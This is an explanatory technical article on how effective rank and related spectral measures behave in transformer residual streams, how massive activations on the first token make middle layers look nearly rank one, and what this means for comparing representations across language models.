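# Effective rank of transformer residual streams and the alignment of representations between models

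## The residual stream and how two models are compared

Effective rank measures how many directions a set of vectors occupies. It can be very small in transformer language models such as GPT and Llama, where the internal vectors at some layers have thousands of coordinates but almost all their variance lies along a single direction. Representation alignment is the degree to which the internal vectors of two models agree, on the same inputs, after a permitted transformation such as a rotation. (It is unrelated to "alignment" in the sense of AI agreeing with human values.) Low effective rank makes representation alignment harder to measure. If both models' vectors lie mostly along one line, a map fitted between them can score well by matching that line alone, and a high score is then little evidence that the other information in the vectors matches.

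### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be short words, parts of longer words, or punctuation marks. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and the model looks up a starting vector for each one in a learned table called the embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 model and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately.

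Neither block overwrites the vector it starts from. It computes an update and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, a token's vector is the sum of its embedding and the outputs of all the blocks so far. It has a few hundred coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. With x for one token's vector, a layer performs two steps:

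x′ = x + Attention(norm(x)), where the attention block also takes in the normalised vectors of earlier tokens

x″ = x′ + MLP(norm(x′))

*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) gives the same pair of equations without the "norm", a common shorthand. Elhage and colleagues also leave it out, reasoning that normalisation is, up to a scalar, a fixed operation that can be folded into the neighbouring weights. That scalar matters here because it differs from token to token. Most recent models divide a token's vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiply each coordinate by a learned constant. (The older layer normalisation first subtracts the average of the coordinates.) If one vector is a thousand times as long as its neighbours, its divisor is also a thousand times as large, so the block receives all of them at about the same length.

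In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) followed the first token through six models and found that the length of its vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers. Per-token normalisation keeps such a token from dominating the others inside the model, but the token can still dominate a statistic computed from the unnormalised vectors of the whole text. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, the first with a vector of length 1,000 and the rest with vectors of length 1. The squared length is 1,000,000 for the first token and 999 for all the others together, so the first token contributes 99.9 per cent of the sum of squared lengths.

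*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on a Columbia University website, explains that although the stream is additive, adding a vector v at one layer does not mean that the stream ten layers later is simply its old contents plus v. Every block in between has received a changed input and returned a changed output, and both the MLP and the normalisation are non-linear. A close match between two models' vectors at one layer therefore does not establish what a vector from one model will do when inserted into the other, which has to be tested separately.

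### Three forms of activation matrix

To study a layer, researchers run text through the model and collect that layer's residual-stream vectors in a table called the activation matrix, with one row per vector and one column per coordinate. The matrix has three usual forms, and published figures for "the rank of a layer" can differ a good deal depending on which form was used.

One form of the matrix holds all the tokens of a single text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues build such a matrix for each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, compute their statistics for each text, and average the results. Another form pools the tokens of many texts. This is the natural form for fitting a map between models, since every token supplies one training example. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fits its maps this way, minimising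 a squared error token by token. The third form keeps one vector per text, either the last token's vector or the average over all tokens. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses both a single-text matrix and a matrix of averages, because the spread of tokens within a prompt and the spread of whole prompts within a dataset are different properties of a layer.

The first token's unusually large vector affects these matrices in different ways. It appears once in a single-text matrix and once per text in a pooled matrix, nearly identical each time. A matrix of last tokens omits it. In a matrix of averages, it is mixed into every row. If a 100-token text has a first vector of length 1,000 and 99 others of length 1, the first contributes a vector of length 10 to the average, while the others together contribute one shorter than 1. In a 200-token text, the first token's contribution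 has length 5. A direction that dominates a matrix of averages may therefore partly reflect how long the texts were.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) averaged over tokens when comparing language models with vision models, and truncated all values above the 95th percentile because transformers are known for outliers. Using the last token alone gave no strong sign of agreement. Such choices tend to appear in appendices, but they can determine how much of a result is due to the first token.

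### Centring, singular values and rank

Three tokens in an imaginary model with a three-coordinate stream are enough to show the remaining tools.

| Token | Vector | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1, 5) | (6, 0, 0) |
| B | (1, 2, 5) | (−3, 1, 0) |
| C | (1, 0, 5) | (−3, −1, 0) |

Centring subtracts the average row, here (4, 1, 5), from every row. This removes whatever all the rows share, such as the column of fives. Token A's large value shrinks from 10 to 6 but does not disappear, because the other tokens lack it, and their entries in that column become −3.

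The singular values of a matrix measure how far its rows extend along a series of perpendicular directions. The first direction is the one with the largest sum of squared projections of the rows, and the largest singular value is the square root of that sum. In the centred table, this direction is the first coordinate axis, where the sum is 36 + 9 + 9 = 54 and the singular value is about 7.35. The perpendicular direction with the next largest sum is the second coordinate axis, with a sum of 2 and a singular value of about 1.41. The third singular value is 0. The list of singular values, from largest to smallest, is called the spectrum. Dividing the squared singular values 54 and 2 by the number of rows minus one gives variances of 27 and 1, so the first direction accounts for 27/28 of the variance, or 96 per cent.

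This reading holds only for a centred matrix. Without centring, the squared singular values measure the rows' distance from the origin, which depends on both their spread and the position of their average. The uncentred table has singular values of about 12.3, 5.3 and 1.4, and its leading direction accounts for 84 per cent of the sum of their squares. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use uncentred matrices, while several common similarity scores use centred ones, so the results should not be compared without checking for this difference.

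Exact rank is the number of nonzero singular values, which is three for the uncentred table and two for the centred one. It cannot exceed the number of rows or the number of columns, so a text of 500 tokens in a model with a 4,096-coordinate stream has a rank of at most 500, or 499 after centring. Exact rank counts every direction with any variation equally, however small the variation. If the second coordinates of B and C in the centred table were 0.001 and −0.001 instead of 1 and −1, the rows would lie almost on a line, but the exact rank would still be two. Real activations nearly always vary at least a little in every available direction. Effective rank weights each direction by its share of the total, so it distinguishes these slight variations from large ones.

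### Why coordinates do not correspond

Comparing two models' residual streams coordinate by coordinate fails even when the models have the same design. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and rotating every weight matrix that interacts with it to match, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Nothing in the architecture therefore makes two training runs use the same axes. In practice, some coordinates do stand out in trained models (the extreme values on the first token sit in just a few of them), but nothing makes those the same coordinates in the next model. Models can also differ in width. GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 coordinates, while GPT-2 medium's have 1,024.

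Researchers can get around this in two ways. They can compare quantities that do not depend on the axes, such as the pairwise similarities between inputs, which centred kernel alignment (CKA) condenses into a score from 0 to 1. They can also fit a transformation from one model's representations to the other's and measure the remaining disagreement. A Procrustes map allows only a rotation or reflection, while an affine map allows any linear map plus a constant vector.

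Both approaches require knowing which row in one matrix corresponds to which row in the other. This is simple for two models with the same tokenizer, since token 12 of a text is the same piece of text in both. If the tokenizers differ, one may cut "unbelievable" into "un" and "believable" and the other into "unbeliev" and "able", and a longer text then has different numbers of rows in the two matrices. One remedy is to pair whole texts, with one vector each. Another is to keep only the tokens that end at the same character of the text, here "believable" and "able". In these models a token's vector can depend only on the text up to and including that token, so the vectors of two tokens that end at the same place are based on the same stretch of text. Some models also place a beginning-of-sequence token before every text and others don't. Extreme values usually occur at the first token, so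 including or dropping that row can change the result.

Comparing two models also requires choosing which layers to compare. Chen and colleagues fix a layer in one model and choose the layer in the other whose activations correlate best with it, which matches layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium. Huh and colleagues score all pairs of layers and keep the maximum. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that the maximum of many scores rises with the number of layers even when two models have nothing in common. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffle the rows of one model, which destroys the correspondence between the two models' rows but leaves everything else intact, and rerun the whole search each time. They then count only the amount by which the unshuffled score exceeds this baseline.

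### What the comparisons are for

Much of the interest in such comparisons comes from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues propose that networks with different training objectives, data and even modalities are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality" in their internal representations, and that larger and more capable models have converged further. Their main evidence was that better language models match vision models more closely in which inputs they place near each other. For 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, they found the ten nearest neighbours of each caption in the language model and of each picture in the vision model, and measured the overlap. It rose with the quality of the language model, but only to 0.16 out of a possible 1. Chance alone would give about 0.01 for a single pair of layers, and somewhat more for the best of many pairs. Huh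 and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement that leaves most of the structure unexplained.

Since then, researchers have disputed what exactly converges. After their correction, Gröger and colleagues find that the trend largely disappears from scores that compare all inputs at once, but survives in scores that compare which inputs are near neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, answer that this contrast confuses the scale at which inputs are compared with whether their distances are compared. They linked all the inputs of each model into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that joins every point, and compared which links two models share. That agreement also grows with model size, even though it concerns the data as a whole. When they also required the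 lengths of the shared links to match, both the agreement and the trend weakened, and the same happened with near neighbours. This matters for maps between models because a rotation preserves every distance, so two sets of vectors with different distances cannot be rotated onto each other, however closely their neighbours match. However, the evidence comes from pairing vision or video models with language models, and two language models may well have more in common.

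The other motive is to avoid rebuilding interpretability tools for every model, since a good map would let researchers build a tool once and move it. These tools include probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property of the text from the residual stream; steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to change the output in a chosen way; and sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a stream vector down into a few active features out of many thousands. Chen and colleagues moved a sparse autoencoder from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter model in the same family. The transferred copy was worse than one trained on the larger model, but using it as a starting point for further training cut the computation needed to reach a high standard by 30 to 50 per cent, including the computation used to fit the map. All their pairs come from within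 one family and share a tokenizer, so the experiment does not show how well such transfers work between unrelated models.

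## What effective rank measures

Effective rank weights directions by size, so it can take any value from 1 up to the exact rank. Several formulas share the name, and their results can differ by a factor of a hundred or more on the lopsided spectra of language models.

### The original definition

The term comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a version of rank that an optimisation program could lower gradually, since exact rank changes only in whole steps. They divide each singular value σ by the sum of all of them, then take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares:

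p_k = σ_k / (σ_1 + σ_2 + … + σ_Q)

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread. If k directions each have a share of 1/k, the entropy is ln k, and its exponential, the effective rank, is k. If one direction has the entire share, the entropy is 0 and the effective rank is 1. All other spectra fall in between. Del Giudice (2020), a tutorial on such measures, describes effective rank as an equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance.

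Roy and Vetterli illustrate this with four variables arranged in a ring, where neighbours have correlation ρ and opposite variables have correlation ρ². The effective rank is 4 at ρ = 0 and about 1.49 at ρ = 0.9, although the exact rank is 4 in both cases. They also prove that rotating a matrix or multiplying it by a nonzero constant leaves its effective rank unchanged. Effective rank can therefore be compared between models even though their axes do not correspond. Rescaling individual rows or coordinates does change it.

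### Squared and unsquared singular values

The matrix in the ring example is a correlation matrix, whose singular values are already variances. The singular values of an activation matrix are not. They have to be squared first, so the same formula gives one number for the activation matrix and another for its covariance matrix. With λ_k for the variance along direction k, the covariance version is:

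q_k = λ_k / Σ λ_j = σ_k² / Σ σ_j²

covariance effective rank = exp(−Σ q_k ln q_k)

Variance is proportional to the square of the singular value, so a singular value 100 times as large as another corresponds to 10,000 times the variance. Weak directions therefore count for much less in the covariance version.

Roy and Vetterli's interpretation of their measure suits the covariance version better when the matrix holds data. Describing R independent random vectors jointly, each with M coordinates, takes M^R coefficients, but most of these contribute almost nothing. If K is the number that must be kept for the error to vanish, then K^(1/R) approaches the effective rank as R grows, so the effective rank is the average number of coefficients needed per vector. The formula in this derivation uses the variances of the random vectors, which for a cloud of activations are the λ's.

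Usage in machine learning is inconsistent. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) uses the unsquared singular values of an uncentred matrix and adds a tiny constant to each share. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues) gives the covariance formula but calls it RankMe. *Diff-eRank* (Wei, Tan and colleagues) applies the 2007 formula to a covariance matrix, after scaling every centred vector to length 1. From here on, "effective rank" alone means the covariance version, and "RankMe" means the unsquared, uncentred one.

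### One spectrum, eight measures

If one direction in a layer of width 1,024 has 99.5 per cent of the variance and the other 1,023 share the rest equally, the top share is q_1 = 0.995 and each of the others is 0.005/1,023, or about 0.0000049.

The top direction contributes 0.995 × 0.00501 = 0.0050 to the entropy, and the other directions together contribute 0.005 × 12.23 = 0.0611. The total entropy is 0.0661, so the effective rank is exp(0.0661) = 1.07.

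The unsquared version takes square roots first, so the top value becomes 0.9975 and each of the other 1,023 becomes 0.00221. These smaller values add up to 2.26, so the weak directions make up 69 per cent of the summed singular values despite having only half a per cent of the variance. The top direction's share falls to 0.306. The entropy is 0.362 + 5.063 = 5.425, and its exponential, the effective rank, is 227.

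The participation ratio, common in neuroscience, is the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares, or 1/Σ q_k². Here that is 1/0.990025 = 1.01. The sum Σ q_k² is the chance that two randomly chosen units of variance lie along the same direction. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that adding a direction with very little variance (a tiny eigenvalue) barely changes this ratio but raises the exact rank by one.

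*An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) defines stable rank as the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. For a centred matrix this is 1/q_1, here 1/0.995 = 1.005. Stable rank therefore contains the same information as the top direction's share of the variance, and it does not depend on how the remaining variance is spread across the other directions.

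Other measures depend on a cutoff. *DOTResize* (2025), a paper on making language models narrower, defines "effective rank" as the smallest number of eigenvalues whose sum exceeds 99 per cent of the total. In the example that number is 1, but it would be 820 with a cutoff of 99.9 per cent.

Numerical rank is the number of singular values that exceed a cutoff for rounding error. In the rule Garrido and colleagues quote, the cutoff is the largest singular value multiplied by the length of the matrix's longer side and by a constant, about 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers. The weak singular values in the example are 1/451 of the largest, or 0.0022 times its size. With 10,000 rows, the cutoff is 0.001 times the largest singular value, and the numerical rank is 1,024. With 31,000 rows, the cutoff rises to 0.0031 times the largest, and the numerical rank drops to 1, although the spectrum is the same. In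 64-bit arithmetic the constant is far smaller, and all 1,024 directions count in both cases.

| Measure | Example | What it tells |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 1,024 | How many directions vary at all |
| Numerical rank | 1,024 or 1 | How many stand clear of rounding error |
| Unsquared effective rank | 227 | How evenly the singular values are spread |
| Covariance effective rank | 1.07 | How evenly the variance is spread |
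| Participation ratio | 1.01 | The same, with more weight on large shares |
| Stable rank | 1.005 | Total variance as a multiple of the largest |
| Top share | 0.995 | How much variance lies along one direction |
| Count to 99 per cent | 1 | How many directions a close approximation needs |

Four of these belong to one family, (Σ q_k^α)^(1/(1−α)), which gives the exact rank at α = 0, the effective rank in the limit as α approaches 1, the participation ratio at α = 2, and the stable rank in the limit as α grows without bound. A higher α puts more weight on the largest shares, so for any centred matrix the exact rank is the highest, followed by the effective rank, the participation ratio and the stable rank (with ties if the spectrum is flat).

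Deleting a row from a matrix can never raise its exact rank, but *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) shows that it can raise the stable rank. This happens when the deleted row made one direction dominant, so dropping a single token from a text can make a layer look much higher-dimensional.

### A healthy layer at 1.06

The example is close to what a real model produces. In the workshop paper *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) measured the released version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 28 layers and a width of 1,024. Wang used 256 sequences from Dolly, a collection of written instructions and answers, and cut each one at 256 tokens. Each token gave one row, for a total of about 31,000. Wang then repeated the measurement after root-mean-square normalisation, which gives all rows the same length.

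| Layer and treatment | Effective rank | RankMe | RankMe, centred | Top share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 14, raw | 1.06 | 120.13 | 121.24 | 0.995 |
| Layer 14, normalised | 308.96 | 718.24 | 782.25 | 0.058 |
| Last layer, raw | 192.90 | 770.63 | 822.50 | 0.134 |
| Last layer, normalised | 192.19 | 765.11 | 818.28 | 0.131 |

At layer 14 the effective rank is 1.06, almost the same as in the worked example. RankMe is 120, compared with 227 in the example, as expected if the remaining half per cent of variance is spread unevenly. Wang attributes the dominant direction to massive activations, which are extreme values in a few tokens' vectors. Normalisation changes only each vector's length, not its direction from the origin, yet it raises the effective rank from 1.06 to 309, so the low raw value depends on a few tokens having extremely long vectors. Normalisation changes almost nothing in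 the last layer because Wang took those vectors after the model's own final normalisation.

### Badly conditioned is not the same as empty

A layer can have an effective rank of 1.07 out of 1,024 without having discarded nearly all of its information. In the worked example, dividing each direction by its standard deviation (whitening) raises the effective rank to 1,024, and multiplying by the same numbers undoes it. A reversible operation cannot create information, so the original vectors already contained everything in the whitened ones.

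Suppose two kinds of token differ only along one of the weak directions, and their averages are four within-kind standard deviations apart. If both kinds are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the averages classifies about 98 per cent of tokens correctly. A linear probe can find that threshold by putting a large weight on the weak direction.

A "nearly rank-deficient" matrix is badly conditioned, meaning that its largest singular value is many times its smallest. In the worked example the ratio is 451. Solving equations with such a matrix can multiply relative errors by up to this ratio, or by up to its square (about 204,000) if the program works from the covariance matrix. A direction is lost only if its singular value is zero or too small to detect above noise and rounding error. Effective rank does not distinguish a weak direction that carries a clean signal from one that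 carries only noise.

### Too few rows

The number of rows caps effective rank just as it caps exact rank, so 100 centred rows allow an effective rank of at most 99. The cap affects the unsquared version most. If the weak variance in the worked example were spread over 98 directions instead of 1,023, the effective rank would fall from 1.07 to 1.06, but the unsquared version would fall from 227 to 13.

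Estimates are also biased well below the cap. For the participation ratio, Chun and colleagues derive an approximate law for P sampled inputs and Q sampled coordinates:

1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value

In a language model all the coordinates are observed, so only the 1/P term matters. If the true value is 100, P = 483 inputs give an estimate of about 83, and 48 inputs give about 32. The bias comes from terms that multiply a row by itself, and Chun and colleagues remove it by averaging only over products of different rows. The law assumes rows of similar length, so it does not apply to raw matrices in which the rows for a few tokens are a thousand times longer than the rest.

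They tested their correction on a Llama 3 model of width 4,096, using one last-token vector for each of 483 sentences in nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was far below the corrected one, although both generally rose towards the middle layers and fell afterwards. Wang's raw figures show the opposite pattern, with 1.06 in the middle layer and 193 in the last. The models and statistics differ, but so does the treatment of tokens with large norms, because last-token matrices leave out the first token of each text. After Wang normalises the tokens, the middle layer is again higher than the last, at 309 against 192.

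Garrido and colleagues found that 25,600 samples were enough to estimate RankMe closely on their image networks. Wang uses a similar number of rows, 31,000, but they come from only 256 texts, and tokens from the same text are not independent samples.

### Centring

If the data are not centred, the average vector can dominate the spectrum. Suppose a cloud of points has a total variance of 1, spread evenly over 1,024 directions, and its average lies 10 units from the origin. The effective rank is 1,024 with centring but 1.13 without it, because the average contributes 100 of the 101 units of mean squared distance from the origin.

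Centring can also lower effective rank. For the three-token table in the previous section, it lowers effective rank from 1.62 to 1.17 because it removes the average, which had added a second large direction (the column of fives). In Wang's model, centring made little difference to RankMe at layer 14 but raised it from 771 to 823 in the last layer.

### The dimension of a curved surface

All these measures ignore any curvature in the data. Intrinsic dimension instead counts the independent directions in which one can move from a point while staying within the data. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number fixes a position on it, but its effective rank is 2, because its points vary equally in two perpendicular directions. The spectrum alone does not determine intrinsic dimension. A curve that winds through all 1,024 coordinates can have any spectrum, including the one in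 the worked example, and still have an intrinsic dimension of 1, whereas a normally distributed cloud with the same spectrum has an intrinsic dimension of 1,024.

TwoNN, a common estimator of intrinsic dimension, uses each point's distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. For N points, the estimate is N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁). In high dimensions the second neighbour tends to be hardly farther away than the first, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. Noise also raises the estimate because it spreads points in every direction at short range. Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN greatly overestimated the dimension of artificial data with added noise. Their method, a corrected participation ratio computed only on points within a small radius, recovered the known dimension.

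"Intrinsic dimension" has a different meaning in matrix theory. *Lecture notes* (2020) on approximating kernel functions defines it as the trace of a matrix divided by its largest eigenvalue. For a covariance matrix, this is the total variance divided by the largest variance along any direction, which equals the stable rank of the centred data.

### Activations and weights

Papers also report the effective rank of weight matrices, which are fixed after training, whereas activation matrices depend on the input text. Diehl Martinez and colleagues applied the unsquared formula to the matrices through which attention and MLP blocks write to the residual stream in Pythia models, and divided the result by the number of available dimensions. This fraction stayed high for the MLP matrices throughout training in every model size they examined except the smallest, which has 70 million parameters.

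The effective rank of a model's weights does not determine the effective rank of its activations. The identity matrix has the highest possible effective rank, but it leaves an input with an effective rank of 1.07 unchanged. The residual stream can also be high-rank when the weights are low-rank, because each block adds its output to what is already in the stream.

### Rank as a sign of damage

Researchers often interpret a falling rank as a bad sign. This interpretation comes from image networks trained without labels, which can fail by representing all images along only a few directions. Garrido and colleagues compared 110 such networks using RankMe, a measure of effective rank. Within one training method, networks with higher RankMe scores usually classified images better. They advise against using RankMe to compare different methods.

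Language models do not follow the same rule. Li and colleagues tracked effective rank through the pretraining of OLMo and Pythia models, using the last token of 15,000 sequences. The rank fell, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again, while the training loss decreased almost steadily. Accuracy on factual questions improved mostly during the final fall. Wei and colleagues treat a lower rank as evidence that training has removed redundancy. They measured the drop in effective rank from the untrained to the trained model in OPT models of different sizes. On one set of questions, the drop grew from 4.6 to 7.3 as model size increased from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and accuracy rose from 62 to 77 per cent.

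Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B for 1,000 steps using several recipes, some chosen to damage it, with three random seeds per recipe. The healthy recipe used ordinary Dolly data. One harmful recipe raised the learning rate fifteenfold, and another cycled through eight examples. A fourth recipe, restricted to one type of question, did almost no harm. The figures are averages over seeds, measured in the last layer on normalised tokens.

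| Recipe | Held-out loss | Effective rank | RankMe, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.53 | 174.8 | 812.6 |
| High learning rate | 3.15 | 183.2 | lower |
| Eight examples | 4.43 | 329.2 | 877.9 |
| One question type | 2.59 | 179.4 | 816.4 |

The model trained on eight examples had a loss 75 per cent higher than the healthy model's and nearly twice its effective rank. Higher effective rank is usually read as a sign of a healthier model, which would make the worst model appear the healthiest. Variance had moved out of the top direction, where it fell from 84.8 to 74.5 units while the total rose from 650 to 820. In the model trained with the high learning rate, centred RankMe fell, as did the number of directions needed for 95 per cent of the variance. Its effective rank rose slightly, but the rise was within the noise between seeds.

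Wang measured uncentred RankMe in a separate experiment, in which damaged and healthy runs branched off from the same model after 300 healthy steps. Training on eight examples raised uncentred RankMe by 96 to 109. The high learning rate raised it in two seeds and lowered it slightly in the third, while the centred version fell in all three, so centring can change whether a statistic appears to rise or fall. In a further set of branches, trained on mathematics problems, the model got better at those problems but worse on Dolly, and both versions of RankMe rose modestly. The average cosine similarity between tokens was the only statistic that moved in the same direction under every recipe, falling each time.

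Wang also built an alarm that monitored five statistics for changes in either direction. It detected every damaged run within 60 steps, but it was faster than a plain check of held-out loss in only one of nine cases, by ten steps, and it also went off on healthy runs. All of these results come from one small model, and the large rise in rank came from one kind of damage. Wang reports the effects of damage only for the last layer, so it is unknown how the effective rank of 1.06 at layer 14 would have responded, though it could hardly have fallen because the minimum is 1.

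## How one token can make a layer nearly rank one

Wang attributed the effective rank of 1.06 at layer 14 of Qwen3-0.6B to a few very long token vectors. One such vector per text is enough to bring the effective rank close to one. In many language models, an early MLP block adds a very large vector to the first token, and the residual stream carries it through the middle layers. The last layers then cancel it, or the other tokens' vectors grow until it no longer stands out. As long as the first token's vector is far longer than the rest, its direction accounts for almost all of the sum of squares in the activation matrix, even if the other vectors point in hundreds of different directions.

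### Massive activations and sink tokens

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave these extreme values their name in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They found that a few activations can be 100,000 times as large as the others. In LLaMA2-7B, the extreme values appear in two fixed coordinates out of 4,096, and only on the first token of a text and the first period or newline. Their size hardly depends on the text, so Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to every input. Later tokens direct much of their attention to the tokens with extreme values, so researchers call those tokens attention sinks, or sink tokens.

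### An early MLP block writes the vector

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the extreme values to a single layer, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer (layer 7 in Qwen3-4B). Before that layer, the first token's vector is about as long as the others. At layer 7, the normalisation step amplifies it more than the other tokens' vectors, and the MLP block then amplifies it much further, making its activations several hundred times as large as they were one layer earlier. The jump came at the same layer for questions, mathematics and open-ended prose, and for texts of both 10 tokens and more than 1,000.

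The layer differs between model families but is usually early. Shi and colleagues place it at layer 2 in Mistral-7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, agree on Qwen3-8B and find two such layers, the fourth and fifth, in Qwen2.5-7B. Findings conflict for Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues give layer 6 for Llama 3.1, while Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, give the second layer for a DeepSeek model built on Llama. These findings may differ because Mao and colleagues look for an MLP output above 100 in some coordinate, while Shi and colleagues look for a sudden jump in the token's overall size.

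An MLP block can produce such a jump because of its gated design, which most recent models share. The block computes two lists of numbers from the normalised vector h, multiplies them entry by entry, and passes the result through a third matrix:

MLP(h) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate h) × W_up h)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. If one coordinate of h is large enough to dominate both lists, doubling it doubles both factors and so quadruples the output.

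In LLaMA-3.2-1B, Mao and colleagues found that one coordinate, number 894, triggers the jump. In one example its value was 8.8 on the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 on the others. When they fed the block random vectors and moved the largest value into coordinate 894, the output contained massive activations. When they moved it into either of two other coordinates, the output did not. A large value in coordinate 894 is therefore sufficient, but may not be necessary. When they overwrote it on the first token with values as low as −2.5, the token still received 89 per cent of the attention in the next layer, the same as before.

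The same calculation explains why the output is nearly constant. When coordinate 894 is large, the product of the two lists is large in essentially one position, so the output is close to a multiple of one column of W_down. That column is fixed after training, and most of its weight lies in a few coordinates. The text can change the multiplier but has little effect on the direction. In the five other models that Mao and colleagues examined, two or three columns of similar shape usually share this role.

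Sun, Canziani and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which SiLU barely changes its input for the sink token. Mao and colleagues found this approximately true in only one of their six models, LLaMA-2-7B. In both accounts, the output grows with the square of the input along a fixed direction, which is enough to produce the effect on rank. Massive activations also don't require a gated MLP, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues got activations of about the same size in a model with the older, ungated MLP. When they replaced the MLP blocks with attention blocks, the values still grew, but more gradually and to about a sixth of the size.

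The first token plays this role because it can attend only to itself. Each attention block therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and in the early layers these maps turn its vector towards the direction that the MLP amplifies. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried nearly every vocabulary item in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, more than 98 per cent of the items developed massive activations there, though they rarely did so later in a text. Periods and newlines can develop them in the same way because, in some early attention heads, they attend mostly to themselves.

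### The vector persists, then loses its lead

Blocks only add to the residual stream, so a large vector stays until a later block cancels it. In the middle layers, updates to the affected coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the values already there. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that without residual connections, massive activations still appeared in early layers but mostly did not persist through the network.

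The first token's vector also stays nearly the same from text to text. Shi and colleagues compared it across inputs to Qwen3-4B and found that its direction hardly varied after layer 7. This model adds no special beginning-of-sequence token, so the first tokens were different words with different embeddings, and the similarity must have arisen inside the network.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that late blocks cancel the massive activations by writing values of about the same size and opposite sign. In LLaMA-2-7B, the MLP of layer 31 out of 32 does this. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues emphasise the other tokens, whose average length starts to rise around 40 to 60 per cent of the way through the model. By the last layers, the first token is less than ten times as long as the others, down from more than a thousand times. Shi and colleagues report that massive activations appear again in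 the last two layers. This may be the same cancellation, since a block can remove a huge value only by writing another huge value.

### Why one long row dominates the spectrum

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a long first token must create a dominant direction. Their matrix is uncentred and has one row per token of a single text. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let θ_i be the angle between token i and the first token. The alignment α is the average of cos²θ_i over the other tokens, weighted by their squared lengths. It is 0 if they are all perpendicular to the first token and 1 if they all lie along its line. The theorem states that the largest singular value satisfies

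σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The square of the largest singular value is the largest sum of squared projections onto any single direction, so it is at least as large as the sum for the first token's own direction. The first token contributes its full squared length, M, to that sum. Each other token i contributes its squared length times cos²θ_i, and by the definition of α these contributions add up to αR. The square of the largest singular value is therefore at least M + αR.

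The squared singular values add up to M + R, so the top direction's share of the total is at least

p = (M + αR) / (M + R)

If the matrix has exact rank r, the entropy of its spectrum is highest when the other r − 1 directions divide the remainder equally. This gives an upper limit:

entropy ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1)

The bound holds when p is at least 1/r, and its exponential is an upper bound on the effective rank (computed here without centring).

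Suppose a text has one sink token and 500 ordinary tokens whose vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to the sink's vector. The exact rank can then be as high as 501.

| Length of the sink | Top share, at least | Effective rank, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 278 |
| 22.4 | 0.50 | 45 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | 1.007 |

If a sink is ten times as long as its neighbours, the share of the total along its direction is only guaranteed to be at least a sixth. The guaranteed share reaches one half when the sink's length is the square root of the number of ordinary tokens, here 22.4, and 99 per cent when the sink is about ten times as long as that. To make the layer nearly rank one, the sink's length, measured in ordinary token lengths, must therefore be well above the square root of the text's length. A longer text can therefore have a higher effective rank at the same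 layer of the same model. With a million ordinary tokens, a sink of length 1,000 guarantees a top share of only one half.

These figures are lower bounds, and alignment between the other tokens and the sink can raise them. If the ordinary tokens were all at 45 degrees to the sink of length 10, α would be 0.5 and the guaranteed share would rise from 0.17 to 0.58. If a text has two sinks of length 1,000 that point the same way, together they guarantee a share of 0.99975. If they point in different directions, there can be two dominant directions instead of one.

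Under the theorem, the effective rank can fall from hundreds to nearly 1 while the vectors of the 500 ordinary tokens keep exactly the same lengths and angles to one another. This is another reason not to interpret a low effective rank as lost information.

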